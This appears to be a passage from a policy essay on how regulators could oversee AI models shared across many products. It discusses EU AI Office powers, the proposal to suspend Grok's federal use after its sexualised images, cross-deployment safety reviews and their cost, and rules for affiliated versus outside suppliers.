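The EU's AI Office can already restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 75 of the AI Act also lets it supervise some systems built on that model. But its powers over models are clearest for systemic risks, which may not include a fault such as omitting the word "not". To close this gap, lawmakers would need to let a model authority act on any fault in shared weights that could injure people through regulated products, even if the fault is unrelated to advanced capabilities.

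An order to the developer reaches every product at once, which makes it both powerful and dangerous. Suppose the authority orders an overnight rollback to the previous version, which makes the pump safe again. The platform may have been using the new version because it recognises a new kind of fraud, and the maintenance company has checked its task cards only against the new version. The authority should therefore have to consult the sector regulators first, except in an emergency, as financial supervisors already do before major sanctions.

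The authority would also need people who understand frontier models, and developers pay such people far more than governments do. DORA's joint teams partly address this by letting experts from several agencies examine one supplier together. Sector regulators should keep the final decision on whether the pump or the car is safe enough, because expertise in AI models does not extend to infusion pumps or cars.

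### When a failure in one use should trigger review of the others

US government agencies were using Grok when its sexualised images spread in January 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that month that his department would add it to its networks. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen argues that the government should suspend all federal use until it has completed a full safety review. He relies on existing powers. Under White House guidance, agencies should keep assessing the AI they buy and stop using it if new evidence shows risks they can't adequately reduce. Branch considers the images such evidence. More than thirty organisations had warned the White House about Grok months earlier, and xAI's fixes were incomplete. He adds that a suspension would be temporary and not a punishment.

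The obvious reply is that risk depends on the use. An official who asks Grok to summarise a contract isn't generating images, which xAI has said a separate model produces. The image tool's failures reveal almost nothing about how often the summaries are wrong. Branch answers several other objections, including that all language models have flaws, but doesn't really answer this one.

Branch's argument is stronger as a claim about the developer. If xAI released an image tool with weak safeguards after repeated warnings, an agency has reason to doubt how carefully xAI tested the text model too. That doubt justifies asking questions about every use at once, and stopping any use where a mistake could do serious harm or where the developer won't answer. It doesn't justify an automatic ban on summarising contracts. Branch also argues that the government damages its reputation by using Grok. He may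 be right, but that has little to do with whether a particular use is safe.

In February, six senators asked Hegseth whether his department had reviewed Grok's earlier incidents before the announcement, and how it would keep SpaceX, itself a defence contractor, from seeing the department's prompts and logs (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). It is unclear whether the department replied. A rule on cross-deployment review would require written answers to questions like these by a deadline.

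The scope of a safety review could depend on which layer of the product caused the fault. A serious fault in the weights would trigger a review of every product that runs on that version. Everyone would assume that the weights were at fault until the developer proved that one product's system prompt was the cause, and then the review could normally be limited to that product. Under this rule, Tesla would have needed to see the tests behind xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts before putting Grok in its cars.

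Whether to suspend a product during its review should depend on how well it works without the model, so the pump's feature would be turned off and the platform's moderation would probably stay on.

For a small group the burden is light. If the illustrative developer has 12 serious failures a year, and three other companies each spend 40 hours reviewing every failure, the reviews take 1,440 hours a year, less than one full-time job. For a developer with 1,000 business customers, the same number of failures would require almost 12,000 reviews and 480,000 hours of work, enough for about 270 full-time jobs. For a developer of that size, the rule would have to require a notice to every customer but a review only where an error could injure someone.

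### Affiliates and outside suppliers

Suppose an independent developer's model runs in pumps made by 40 manufacturers, while the illustrative developer serves one affiliated manufacturer. A law that covered only affiliated companies would regulate the smaller risk and ignore the larger one. Financial groups that combine banking and insurance have a similar complaint. LexBlog's *European Supervisory Authorities publish report on BigTech firms in EU financial services* (2024) notes that they face group-wide rules, while technology groups that sell financial services without owning a bank do not.

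The objection is right about most of the options. The model file, the incident channel, oversight of the developer and cross-deployment review all deal with dependence on shared weights, which is just as dangerous when the customers are unrelated. Those duties should depend on how many regulated products use the model and how badly an error in those products could hurt people. Common ownership justifies only a few extra rules, such as outside testing before adoption and terms at least as good as an unrelated buyer would get. These rules would require a group to do only what a careful outside buyer does anyway, and the group could keep its close cooperation. That answers the complaint a group may make that the rules punish it for cooperation that makes its products safer.

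A threshold based on reach will give developers just below it a reason to stay there, and those far above it will ask for waivers, as some financial groups have. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to supervise, because their developers often don't know who uses them and can't withdraw a copy that a carmaker runs on its own servers. The company deploying such a model would have to register its product and watch for faults itself.
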